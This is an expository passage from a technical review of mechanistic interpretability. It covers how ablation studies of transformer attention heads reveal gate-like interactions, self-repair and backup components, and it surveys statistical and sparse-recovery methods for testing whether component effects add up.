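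Chen and colleagues checked these labels by removing one or two connections from each gate, and found that removing one OR connection had little effect. This is weak support for the labels because the result was almost guaranteed. They had labelled connections OR partly because noising showed little effect. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, the method mislabels ADDER connections as AND. Chen and colleagues give both circuits the same number of connections to address this. They acknowledge that the combined circuits preserve the model's behaviour no better than ordinary ones. Others have adopted the framework. *CLUE* (2025) applies it to choosing which parts of a model to change to make it forget something, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses it to study how circuits change in later training.

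### Where the gates fail

Some of the measured effects have signs that don't fit an AND, OR or ADDER gate. Restoring name mover 9.6 to a corrupted run helps, but removing it from a clean run also helps. In these gates, an input that helps in one setting can't do harm in the other. A larger combination of gates could reproduce the reversal, but only if some inputs reduce the output.

S-inhibition head 8.6 and negative name mover 10.7 have a positive interaction that resembles an OR gate, even though neither head replaces the other. Ablating 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.249 in the intact network, but by only 0.619 when 8.6 is already ablated. Head 10.7 therefore lowers the logit difference about half as much without 8.6, which suggests interference rather than backup.

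Noising and denoising single components can both miss important components, even in a network built entirely from AND and OR gates. Suppose the score is 1 when at least two of three components work, and 0 otherwise. Noising any one of them leaves two working, so the score stays at 1. Denoising any one leaves two corrupted, so the score stays at 0. Each component's noising effect, pure effect and INT are therefore all 0, although the network depends completely on the three components. So combining noising and denoising improves the search but doesn't replace joint ablations.

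### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller illustrates overdetermination with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it alone. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy hadn't thrown hers.

Mueller treats backup heads as cases of preemption, since the main component somehow prevents its backup from contributing. He thinks these are easier to find than overdetermined causes, because an experimenter can ablate a component already known to matter and see which others then become important. But the experimenter must first find the main component, and if its backup compensates completely, ablating either one alone shows no effect. Partial compensation, as with head 9.9, only makes the effect of ablating the main component smaller.

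When an effect is overdetermined, ablating one component at a time may reveal none of its causes, which leaves an experimenter no obvious place to start. Mueller describes two neurons that each push a third almost to its maximum, so that removing either one makes little difference. He recommends patching in both of the directions Heimersheim and Nanda describe and, more generally, activating components that are normally inactive as well as ablating active ones. He also warns that networks may store certain kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, a search that misses some redundant causes in order to stay tractable would systematically miss those kinds of information.

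In 2024, Mueller noted that simultaneous overdetermination had not yet been demonstrated in large language models, where several causes of one effect usually add up. A set of rows in DNABERT-2 looks like a candidate. Ablating them together did about 72 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone. But DNABERT-2 is a DNA model, and there is no proof that the rows do the same job.

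Mueller also proposed testing methods on small models with redundancy built in, and the need for this is now clearer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in 129 transformers that Tracr compiled from programs, and found it close to zero in 99. Researchers use such compiled models in benchmarks because they know the right answer in advance. In most of these models, noising and denoising give nearly the same result, so a method that ignores interactions can score well and still fail on a trained network. Compiled models are piecewise affine, meaning that they consist of flat pieces, but interactions can still arise when the four runs fall on different pieces. For example, the function max(0, a + b − 1) consists of flat pieces and is an AND gate. The first version of their paper had predicted no interaction at all because compiled models are piecewise affine.

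### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report INT as a finding instead of trying to remove it. Their results support the case against removing it well, since the pure effect that remains misses 12 of the 26 circuit heads and so is no better as a general measure of importance. Measuring INT also takes little compute, because the clean and corrupted runs are the same for every component. Testing all 144 heads takes 288 patched runs, compared with 10,296 to test every pair of heads.

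INT is harder to interpret. Its sign separates the main groups of heads in the indirect object circuit quite well, since it is negative for the name movers and positive for the heads that feed them. But it doesn't indicate which backup heads respond when the name movers are missing. Head 10.10 has the most negative INT of the backups (−0.368) and hardly responds, while head 11.2 has an INT of +0.002 and responds most. INT compares a head with everything in its bypass at once, so a negative value could come from another head, several heads or the normalisation of the residual stream.

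The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts is larger than the average effect. The interpretation of the signs is based mainly on one circuit, where researchers had already worked out the heads' roles by ablating them in groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that INT doesn't replace these experiments and propose using it to guide them.

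A large INT is good evidence that a component's measured importance depends on other components, and a reason to test it again with some of them ablated. A small INT is much weaker evidence of independence, because interactions with different parts of the bypass can cancel, and a component in a two-out-of-three arrangement has an INT of exactly zero.

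## Self-repair, backup components and redundancy

When an experimenter ablates a component of a transformer, changes in later layers often compensate for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair makes the damage from a single ablation smaller than the component's own contribution. It also makes the damage from ablating both the component and the one that repairs it super-additive, because the second ablation removes the repair.

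Detecting self-repair requires two measurements of the same component. Its direct effect on an answer is the amount its output adds to the answer's logit, with all other outputs and the normalisation scale fixed at their intact values. Its total effect is the fall in the logit when the experimenter ablates the component and lets everything downstream recompute. This is the damage with the logit as the score. The two effects are equal if nothing downstream changes in response. If a head adds 1 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.7.

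### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the direct and total effects of ablating layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output at the last token with its outputs on 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes a layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it.

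To find out why, they recorded the direct effect of every other layer before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. The paper's title refers to the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when one was cut off.

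In the middle layers, where these changes were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the repair was also quite predictable there. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the later compensation explained 92% of the variance across prompts. Almost all of this compensation came from MLP layers suppressing the logit less, so the most predictable case of the Hydra effect involves hardly any new heads taking over.

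### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Their main experiments tested several model families on a million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Most heads matter on few tokens, so they averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

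On average, self-repair partly made up for ablating many of the heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely. In Pythia-410M, later components made up almost none of the loss from ablating a given head on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where ablating a helpful head therefore improved the prediction. Head 20.14 had substantial direct effects, but they showed no clear relation to the damage from ablating it. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that earlier results were noisy because ablating a whole layer is so drastic, but the results for single heads were no less noisy. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

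### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Part of the repair needs no change in any head or MLP layer. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, because components that predict the same token tend to write in similar directions. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller length, ρ′ instead of ρ, and every remaining contribution grows:

change in logit = (ρ/ρ′ − 1)·(original logit) + (ρ/ρ′)·(change in the head's direct effect).

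Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and ρ/ρ′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5. The repair can be large relative to one head's effect because the scale multiplies the whole logit.

Pythia models make it possible to isolate the effect of the final normalisation on self-repair, because their attention and MLP layers run in parallel and nothing else comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair there. For one such head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation scale fell on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation of another last-layer head could raise the logit the head had supported.

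They estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting the figure for each token to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe 30% as its approximate maximum share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restores half of a direct effect, for example, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair. They treat the number as a rough indication. The share also depends heavily on the setting. In four models judging whether statements were true, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation.

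### Suppressors that relax

Some heads lower the logit of a token that earlier components have already promoted, a behaviour known as copy suppression. If an ablation removes the promotion, these heads lower the logit less. The negative name movers in the indirect object circuit behave this way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that ablating one of them, head 10.7, raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact network but lowers it by 0.27 after the three name movers are ablated. The head's effect changes by 1.52, from harmful to slightly helpful, whereas the corresponding changes for all eight backup name movers total only 1.06.

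MLP layers have a similar effect, which Rushing and Nanda traced to individual neurons. In what they call anti-erasure, a neuron that partly erases a head's output erases less when the head is ablated. A few neurons can account for much of a layer's repair. In Llama-7B, the single most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens examined. The most helpful neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Picking out the most helpful neurons exaggerates their importance, because many others change slightly in both directions and their effects largely cancel.

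### Telling a suppressor from a backup

Suppressors and backups can look identical in most measurements. Suppose component A adds 1 to the score. A later component could be a suppressor that subtracts 0.7 when A is present or, in a different network, a backup that adds 0.7 when A is absent. Let a equal 1 when A is in place and 0 when it is ablated, and define b the same way for the later component.

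| | Suppressor | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Score | a − 0.7·a·b | a + 0.7·(1 − a)·b |
| Direct effect of A | 1 | 1 |
| Damage from ablating A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Damage from ablating the later component | −0.7 | 0 |
| Damage from ablating both | 0.3 | 1 |
| Interaction | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Damage from the later component once A has gone | 0 | 0.7 |

Only the damage from ablating the later component distinguishes the two networks. When A is removed, this damage changes from −0.7 to zero for the suppressor and from zero to 0.7 for the backup. The self-repair and the interaction are 0.7 in both networks. Freezing the later component at its intact output, so that it can't respond to the loss of A, also does a further 0.7 of damage in both.

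Both mechanisms appear to operate in the indirect object task. Gong and colleagues measured how much the heads wrote directly towards the right name before and after they set the three name movers to zero:

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact | Direct contribution, name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
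| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

The name movers' direct effect of 2.52 is nearly as large as the whole logit difference of 2.57, but ablating them lowers the logit difference by only 0.28. Gong and colleagues attribute the small drop to the eight backup heads. But by their figures, the other heads, which include the negative name movers, compensated for slightly more of the loss than the backups did.

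### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation, or CoAx, to find backups. The user supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. For every other head u, the method measures the effect of ablating u twice, once with S in place and once with S missing, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows:

score(u) = E(effect of u with S missing) − E(effect of u in the intact network).

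Each effect is a list of changes in the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and E turns the list into one number:

E(v) = Σ pₜ·(vₜ − v̄)²,

where vₜ is the change for token t, pₜ is the intact network's probability for that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. E is therefore the variance of the changes, averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves E at zero, as it should, because this doesn't alter the predictions. Changing one token's logit by 1 gives E = p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a token with a probability of one half and about 0.001 for a token with a probability of one in a thousand.

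Subtracting the intact effect removes heads that are important in both conditions. It also distinguishes backups from suppressors. In the two small networks, the size of the later component's effect grows from 0 to 0.7 if it is a backup and shrinks from 0.7 to 0 if it is a suppressor. The method requires no labels or gradients, and with 141 candidate heads it takes 283 evaluations beyond the intact run.

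The paper's first proposition, that a dormant backup can look just like an irrelevant component in the intact network, rests on a constructed network whose logits are

base + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w,

where q is 1 while S is present and 0 once it is missing, b is the backup's activation, and w is a fixed pattern of logits. A second component, n, doesn't appear in the formula. Both b and n have an activation of 1. While q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating either component changes nothing, and the slope of the logits with respect to either activation is zero. All three measurements agree. Once S is missing, q = 0 and the bracket equals b. Ablating the backup now removes w, and ablating n still changes nothing.

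The proof covers only scores built from those three measurements, and other information from an intact network can reveal a backup. In the constructed network, the slope with respect to b changes when q changes, so measuring how the two vary together would reveal the dependence. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues identified the labelled backups very well without ablating anything, by checking which heads attended from the final word to the right name, though this check requires knowing what the backups do.

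Their second proposition connects the method to epistasis. Ablating u with S missing has an effect equal to the joint damage of S and u minus the joint damage of S. Expand both into interactions of every order. Each interaction that doesn't involve u occurs in both expansions and cancels, leaving

effect of u with S missing = I(u) + Σ I(R ∪ u), summed over all non-empty subsets R of S.

I(u) is the effect of u in the intact network, so the growth equals the sum of all the interactions between u and members of S. With three name movers there are seven such terms: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. Two ablation effects are therefore enough to compute their total, although positive and negative terms can cancel. CoAx compares the sizes of the two effects, so its score is not this total. A version that added up only the pair terms recovered the backups almost as well as the full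 method, which suggests that higher-order interactions matter little for finding backups.

### How well it finds the backups

Gong and colleagues judged the rankings by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen labelled backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. CoAx scored 0.941, while the best gradient-based method scored 0.665 using only the intact network. Ranking heads by their effect with the name movers missing, without subtracting their effect in the intact network, scored 0.758. Comparing the two conditions matters more than how the effects are measured, since adding this comparison to the best gradient method raised its score from 0.665 to 0.938.

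The gap over methods that use the intact network is smaller if the ablated heads get a value other than zero.

| Replacement value | Single ablation | CoAx |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Average | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Output at a random position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random value with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

With averages, plain single ablation scores higher than the 0.665 that the paper treats as the strongest intact baseline, but CoAx is still far ahead. Despite CoAx's high ROC-AUC, only four of its top eight heads and six of its top twenty are labelled backups.

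The most convincing control tests the choice of S. Any large disturbance might make late heads seem more important, so Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, change in output and average depth. On new prompts, these substitute sets gave an ROC-AUC of about 0.40, compared with 0.94 for the name movers. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the score to 0.74. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either, because holding the normalisation scale at its intact values raised the score to 0.983.

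Joint ablation measures the interaction between the name movers and their backups. Removing only the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, and removing only the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, so the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. The joint drop is also 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each head individually, which is 0.67.

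To measure how much other heads contribute to self-repair, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze chosen heads at their intact outputs. Freezing the labelled backups reduced performance by a further 0.57, and freezing CoAx's top eight heads reduced it by 0.90. Freezing eight heads chosen by the gradient method, none of them labelled backups, reduced it by 1.36. As the small networks show, preventing a suppressor from weakening harms performance as much as preventing a backup from compensating.

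Eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, have no list of known backups to check against. Gong and colleagues gave these models random sequences of tokens, each repeated once. They took the four strongest induction heads, which help to continue a repeated sequence, as the primary set, and used each method to choose ten more heads. They then ablated all fourteen and compared the damage with that from ablating the same four heads plus ten random ones. Across the eight models, ablating the set with CoAx's choices did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as ablating the set with random heads.

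This is weaker evidence about backups than it appears. The test rewards heads that matter once the induction heads are missing, even if they mattered just as much before. The gradient method that scored 0.665 in GPT-2 small did slightly better on average (6.9 times the random damage, against 6.7), and ordinary single ablation did better in three of the eight models. In a separate test across four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, CoAx scores correlated only weakly with the repair each head contributed (0.12 on average).

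### Labelled backups that do not take over

The high recovery rate seems to conflict with the finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that three heads labelled as backups (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) matter almost exactly as much whether or not the name movers are ablated. The two groups used different ablation methods, however. Gong and colleagues mostly replaced activations with zeros, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with activations from a prompt with different names.

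The ablation method probably isn't the main explanation, because the group becomes more important under both methods when the name movers are ablated, though by different amounts. Averaged over the eight labelled heads, the damage from ablating one head rises from 0.046 to 0.102 with zero ablation, and from 0.056 to 0.189 with activations from the other prompt. CoAx's ranking of the heads also holds for all four replacement values in the table, though none of those is an activation from a matched prompt.

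Wang and colleagues identified backups by applying a threshold to heads' direct effects after removing the name movers, without requiring those effects to have grown. A head that already wrote the correct name before the removal can therefore count as a backup. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 fit that description, since ablating either one alone lowers the logit difference by about 0.11. Rushing and Nanda similarly note that backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated.

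The rule also uses direct effects, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects. An increase in what head 9.0 writes could give the negative name movers in layers 10 and 11 more to suppress, so its direct effect could grow while its total effect stayed the same. Head 10.6 grows by both measures, with its direct contribution rising from 0.07 to 0.21 in one study and its total effect from 0.18 to 0.27 in the other. Measuring both effects for heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 under the same ablation would show whether their direct effects grow while their total effects do not.

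CoAx can score 0.941 despite these three heads because a labelled head only needs to outrank most of the other 133, many of which become less important when the name movers are ablated. The original list may also be incomplete. Gong and colleagues made a second list without ablating name movers. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little, and found three of the labelled backups and two new heads, 11.1 and 11.6.

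### Sub-additive features in a single-cell model

Self-repair makes the damage from ablating components together larger than the sum of the damages from ablating each one alone. Kendiukhov's *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* reports the opposite pattern for sets of three features, but still attributes it to redundancy. The features were directions in the residual stream of Geneformer, a transformer trained on about 100 million cells, and often correspond to a biological process.

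The study divides the size of the joint effect by the sum of the sizes of the single effects. The average ratio was about 0.75 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 94.1% were sub-additive, 5.8% additive and 0.14% super-additive.

Kendiukhov reasons that if several features carry copies of the same information, removing the first produces most of the change, and removing the others adds little. With backups, removing the first would change little, and removing the others would produce most of the change. These predictions differ because "redundant" has two meanings. It can mean that removing each feature has overlapping effects, or that either feature can replace the other, and only the second meaning describes a backup.

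The design makes overlapping effects likely for a simpler reason. Each set contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, usually linked to the same biological process. The earlier features may therefore feed the later ones, and ablating components in series has sub-additive effects.

The study's effect measure could also produce low ratios. It adds up the sizes of single effects without their signs, so two additive effects of +1 and −1 that cancel when combined give a ratio of 0. The effects are also in units of Cohen's d, a mean change divided by a standard deviation, and the paper doesn't specify which standard deviation. Suppose it is the standard deviation of the change across cells, and the features have equal, independent effects. Ablating k features then multiplies the mean change by k but the standard deviation by only √k, so the ratio is 1/√k even if the raw changes are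 additive. This gives 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triples, close to the reported 0.75 and 0.59. The match may be a coincidence, but the raw changes with their signs would show whether the measure explains the low ratios. Without them, the results are poor evidence for redundancy of either kind.

### Learned function or by-product

A network in normal use never loses a layer, so it isn't obvious why training would produce self-repair. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups might come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it may still strengthen the effect. They conjecture instead that training updates occasionally break a component and so favor networks that still work without it. They have no direct evidence for this "natural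 dropout".

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but changed their minds after discovering that normalisation contributes to it as a mathematical side effect. They suggest that other cases could be side effects too, and discuss an explanation they call iterative inference. On this view, many layers make small corrections to a running guess, and several heads can do the same job. The first head to do it also signals that it is done. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head does the job.

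Some of their experiments support iterative inference. When they fed a head's own output back into its input, some heads reduced their direct effect in proportion, as if the job were already done. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups started to move names. However, previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, which counts against the idea, though that observation is informal. If iterative inference is right, training produces the mechanism for its role in the intact network, and repair is still a by-product.

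Ahmad and colleagues argue more strongly that self-repair involves no reaction to damage at all. They used pairs of true and false statements that differ in one detail. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then moved these core neurons gradually from their normal values to the values they have on the opposite statement. The position on this scale is the dose λ, which is +1 in the intact network, 0 halfway and −1 at full reversal. For later neurons and other directions, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

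contribution = constant + γ·λ.

A direction is called a counterweight if its slope γ is negative, meaning that its contribution rises as the core signal weakens. Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two new doses between them fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Many counterweights opposed the right verdict in the intact network. Removing the core signal therefore stops them from opposing it, without any backup component having to become active.

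Gong and colleagues also found evidence against a mechanism that detects a failure and then responds. When they weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average damage from ablating a backup rose in nearly equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. Such a mechanism would more likely produce a jump.

A backup can also produce a straight line with a negative slope. In the small backup network, the later component contributes 0.7·(1 − a), which rises in a straight line as A weakens. The difference shows in the intact network, where a backup contributes zero and a counterweight contributes a negative amount. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect object circuit fit the line, all with negative slopes, and conclude that the known backups are counterweights, but the slopes alone would fit either description. Their main experiments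 also cover a single task, and they chose the directions because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

Most of this evidence favours the view that self-repair is a by-product. Normalisation and suppression account for part of the repair without any component replacing another, and the backups respond gradually, through connections that are already active or ready in the intact network. The evidence is less informative about why training created those connections. Comparing otherwise identical networks trained with and without random removal of components would show how much the pressure to survive damage contributes to them.

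## Testing additivity without ablating every combination

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A researcher can ablate every pair in a network that small, but Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs. Testing every pair in GPT-2 small at the usual 5% threshold would also flag about 515 pairs by chance, even if no two heads interacted.

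### The error in a single interaction

A pairwise interaction combines four average scores. Write Y₀ for the intact network's score, Yᵢ and Yⱼ for the scores with one component ablated, and Yᵢⱼ for the score with both ablated. Then

d(i, j) − d(i) − d(j) = Yᵢ + Yⱼ − Y₀ − Yᵢⱼ.

If each average comes from a different sample of prompts and has a standard error of σ, the interaction has a standard error of 2σ, compared with 1.4σ for the damage from a single ablation.

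Using the same prompts in all four runs removes much of this error. Some prompts are easier than others whichever heads are missing, and this variation cancels when the researcher subtracts the scores prompt by prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point about comparing two models, where a stronger correlation between their scores means a smaller error in the difference. If every pair of the four scores has a correlation of r, and all four vary equally, the standard error of the interaction is 2σ√(1 − r). A correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 2σ to 0.63σ. Without the correlation, the same reduction would take ten times as many prompts.

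The practical rule is to calculate the interaction on each prompt, then take the mean and standard error across prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for comparing models, and gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which apply when questions come in related groups. Prompts for the indirect object task are grouped by template, and a thousand sentences built from 15 templates carry less information than a thousand unrelated ones. Erramilli allowed for this by resampling both the sentence frames and the pairs of names when calculating confidence intervals.

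### Correcting for many tests

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,296 pairs, the threshold becomes 0.05/10,296, or about 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. An interaction must then lie at least 4.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2.0. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of a given size takes only about 3.7 times as many prompts. Testing every triple would raise the requirement only to 5.3 standard errors, so it is the number of runs that makes testing them all impractical, not the correction.

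The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and suits a search for candidates. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one below 0.05 × rank/10,296, and flags that pair and every pair before it. On average, at most 5% of the flagged pairs should be false alarms. This guarantee assumes the tests are independent or positively related, which is doubtful here because all pairs containing a given head reuse its single ablation. A version that allows any dependence makes the threshold about ten times stricter for this many tests. Interpretability has no agreed standard for multiple testing, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists such methods for circuits among the contributions that statisticians could still make.

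Testing fewer pairs is often better than testing more and correcting for multiple comparisons. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured 36 interactions between S-inhibition heads and earlier heads, and all 36 had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, whereas chance alone would produce about two. But the weakest interaction was only −0.004, which is too small to matter. With enough prompts, nearly every pair in a nonlinear network will have a detectable interaction, so a researcher also needs to decide in advance how large an interaction has to be to count.

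The largest of thousands of interaction estimates is usually an overestimate, because a search for large values tends to select pairs whose estimates were inflated by error. Measuring the selected pairs again on new prompts removes this bias.

Checking the results during an experiment and stopping once they look convincing also produces false alarms, because an ordinary confidence interval holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends confidence sequences, which hold at every sample size at once. For a score between 0 and 1, an ordinary interval with error rate δ can extend √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) either side of the average of n measurements. A confidence sequence can be built by replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²), because these smaller error rates add up to δ over all n. After 1,000 measurements at δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.095 instead of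 0.043.

An interaction between scores of this kind can range from −2 to 2, so its margin would be four times as large, or 0.38, which is too wide for most purposes. Asiaee also describes sequences that adapt to the observed variance, which needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples in the paper's experiments. They should help when interactions are measured on shared prompts, because sharing prompts reduces the variance.

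### Exhaustive tests of a chosen few

Ten components have 1,024 combinations, few enough to run them all, as Aghilar and colleagues did for ten heads of GPT-2 small. Twenty components have more than a million. For a larger set, a first check that needs few runs is to compare the damage from ablating all the components together with the sum of the damages from ablating each one alone. In 13 runs, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the 11 name movers and backups together does about twice as much damage as that sum. A match would be weaker evidence of additivity than a mismatch is of interaction, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

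The results also depend on how the researcher chooses the components. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested pairs of MLP neurons with large individual effects, using 184 pairs from the top 30 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs from the top 20 in Qwen3-4B. For each prompt, it compared the sum of the interactions with the shortfall in the single-neuron effects. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, which the paper cites as support for ranking neurons additively. With 16 prompts, though, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. Choosing neurons by their individual effects also excludes any backup neuron that does nothing in the intact network.

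### Regression on random masks

A run with many components ablated gives some information about all of them. COAR relies on this when it fits an additive model to random masks:

score ≈ β₀ + Σ βᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if component i is ablated and 0 otherwise. It uses tens of thousands of masks. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used only 100 to 400 for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, on the assumption that few heads matter for any one task. Ordinary regression can't determine 1,024 coefficients from 100 scores. They therefore used the lasso, which adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. If k heads out of N matter and their effects add up, the number of masks needed grows only in proportion to k·log(N/k). They also ablated every head in roughly the same number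 of masks, because fully random masks measure some heads better than others.

With 100 masks, this method chose five heads whose joint ablation lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 48.4 percentage points. Choosing the five heads that did the most damage when ablated alone took 1,024 runs and gave almost the same drop, 47.9 points. The gap was much wider on a test of whether the model would swear, with 85.4 points from 200 masks and 59.9 from 1,024 single ablations. A greedy search that tested every remaining head again after each removal reached 87.5 points with 5,120 runs. Random masks and the greedy search probably did better because they measure heads while others are missing, so they can detect the importance of heads that have backups.

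Bair and colleagues treat interactions as noise. Including them requires an extra coefficient for each product zᵢzⱼ, for a total of 10,440 coefficients plus a constant for GPT-2 small. The masks must also remove both members of each pair often enough to estimate its coefficient. If each component is missing from 5% of the masks, both members of a pair are missing from only two or three masks in every thousand. Raising the ablation rate to 50% increases this to 250, but it also damages the network severely.

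### Sparse Fourier recovery

*SPEX* looks for interactions of any order without fitting a coefficient to every candidate. It uses the Walsh–Fourier form, in which each set of components has one coefficient, and assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that each of these involves few components. It was developed for the words in a prompt, but the method is the same for heads:

1. Use a random table of zeros and ones to turn each of the 256 possible strings of 8 bits into a mask, and run the network with all 256 masks.
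2. Take the Fourier transform of the 256 scores. This gives 256 values, or bins, each of which is the sum of many of the original coefficients. If a bin contains only one large coefficient, its value is close to that coefficient, but doesn't show which set the coefficient belongs to.
3. Repeat the runs with a chosen group of components switched to the opposite state in every mask. A coefficient changes sign if its set shares an odd number of members with the group. For example, the coefficient of the pair A and B changes sign when A is switched, and again when B is switched, but not when C is switched. The pattern of signs therefore identifies the set.
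4. Subtract each identified coefficient from the other bins that contain it, using three different random tables. This can leave another bin with a single large coefficient, so the process continues.

Switching components one at a time in step 3 would take n repeats. SPEX instead chooses the groups with an error-correcting code, which is designed to recover a message from a noisy signal. It then takes about 5·log₂(n) repeats to identify any set of up to five components.

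SPEX needs about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) runs for n components. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is 27,500 runs, more than twice as many as ablating every pair. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, it is 38,400, less than a tenth of the number of pairs. SPEX is therefore useful mainly for large networks or for interactions among three or more components. Its masks remove about half of the components, so it measures interactions averaged over heavily damaged networks.

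Redundancy can also violate the assumption that few coefficients are large. Suppose any one of eight components is enough to do a job worth 2 points. If we measure damage relative to the intact network, this redundancy is a single eighth-order interaction. In the Fourier form, it is spread evenly over all 255 non-empty sets of the eight components, each with a coefficient of size 1/128. SPEX would probably miss it.

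### Boosted trees

Butler and colleagues reduced the computation required with ProxySPEX, which replaces the coded masks with random ones and the decoding with gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree predicts the score through a series of checks on which components are missing. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest, usually about 200.

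The conversion works from the leaves of each tree back to its root. At a question about component i, if a coefficient is K in the branch where i is in place and L in the branch where i is missing, the combined coefficient is (K + L)/2, and the coefficient of the set with i added is (K − L)/2. For the backup pair with score 2·max(a, b), the first question in a tree might be whether A is in place, with a prediction of 2 if it is. If A is missing, the next question is whether B is in place, with a prediction of 2 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The question about B gives a constant of 1 and a coefficient of 1 for B. Combining this with the other branch gives a constant of 3/2 and coefficients of 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and −1/2 for the pair, which match the score exactly.

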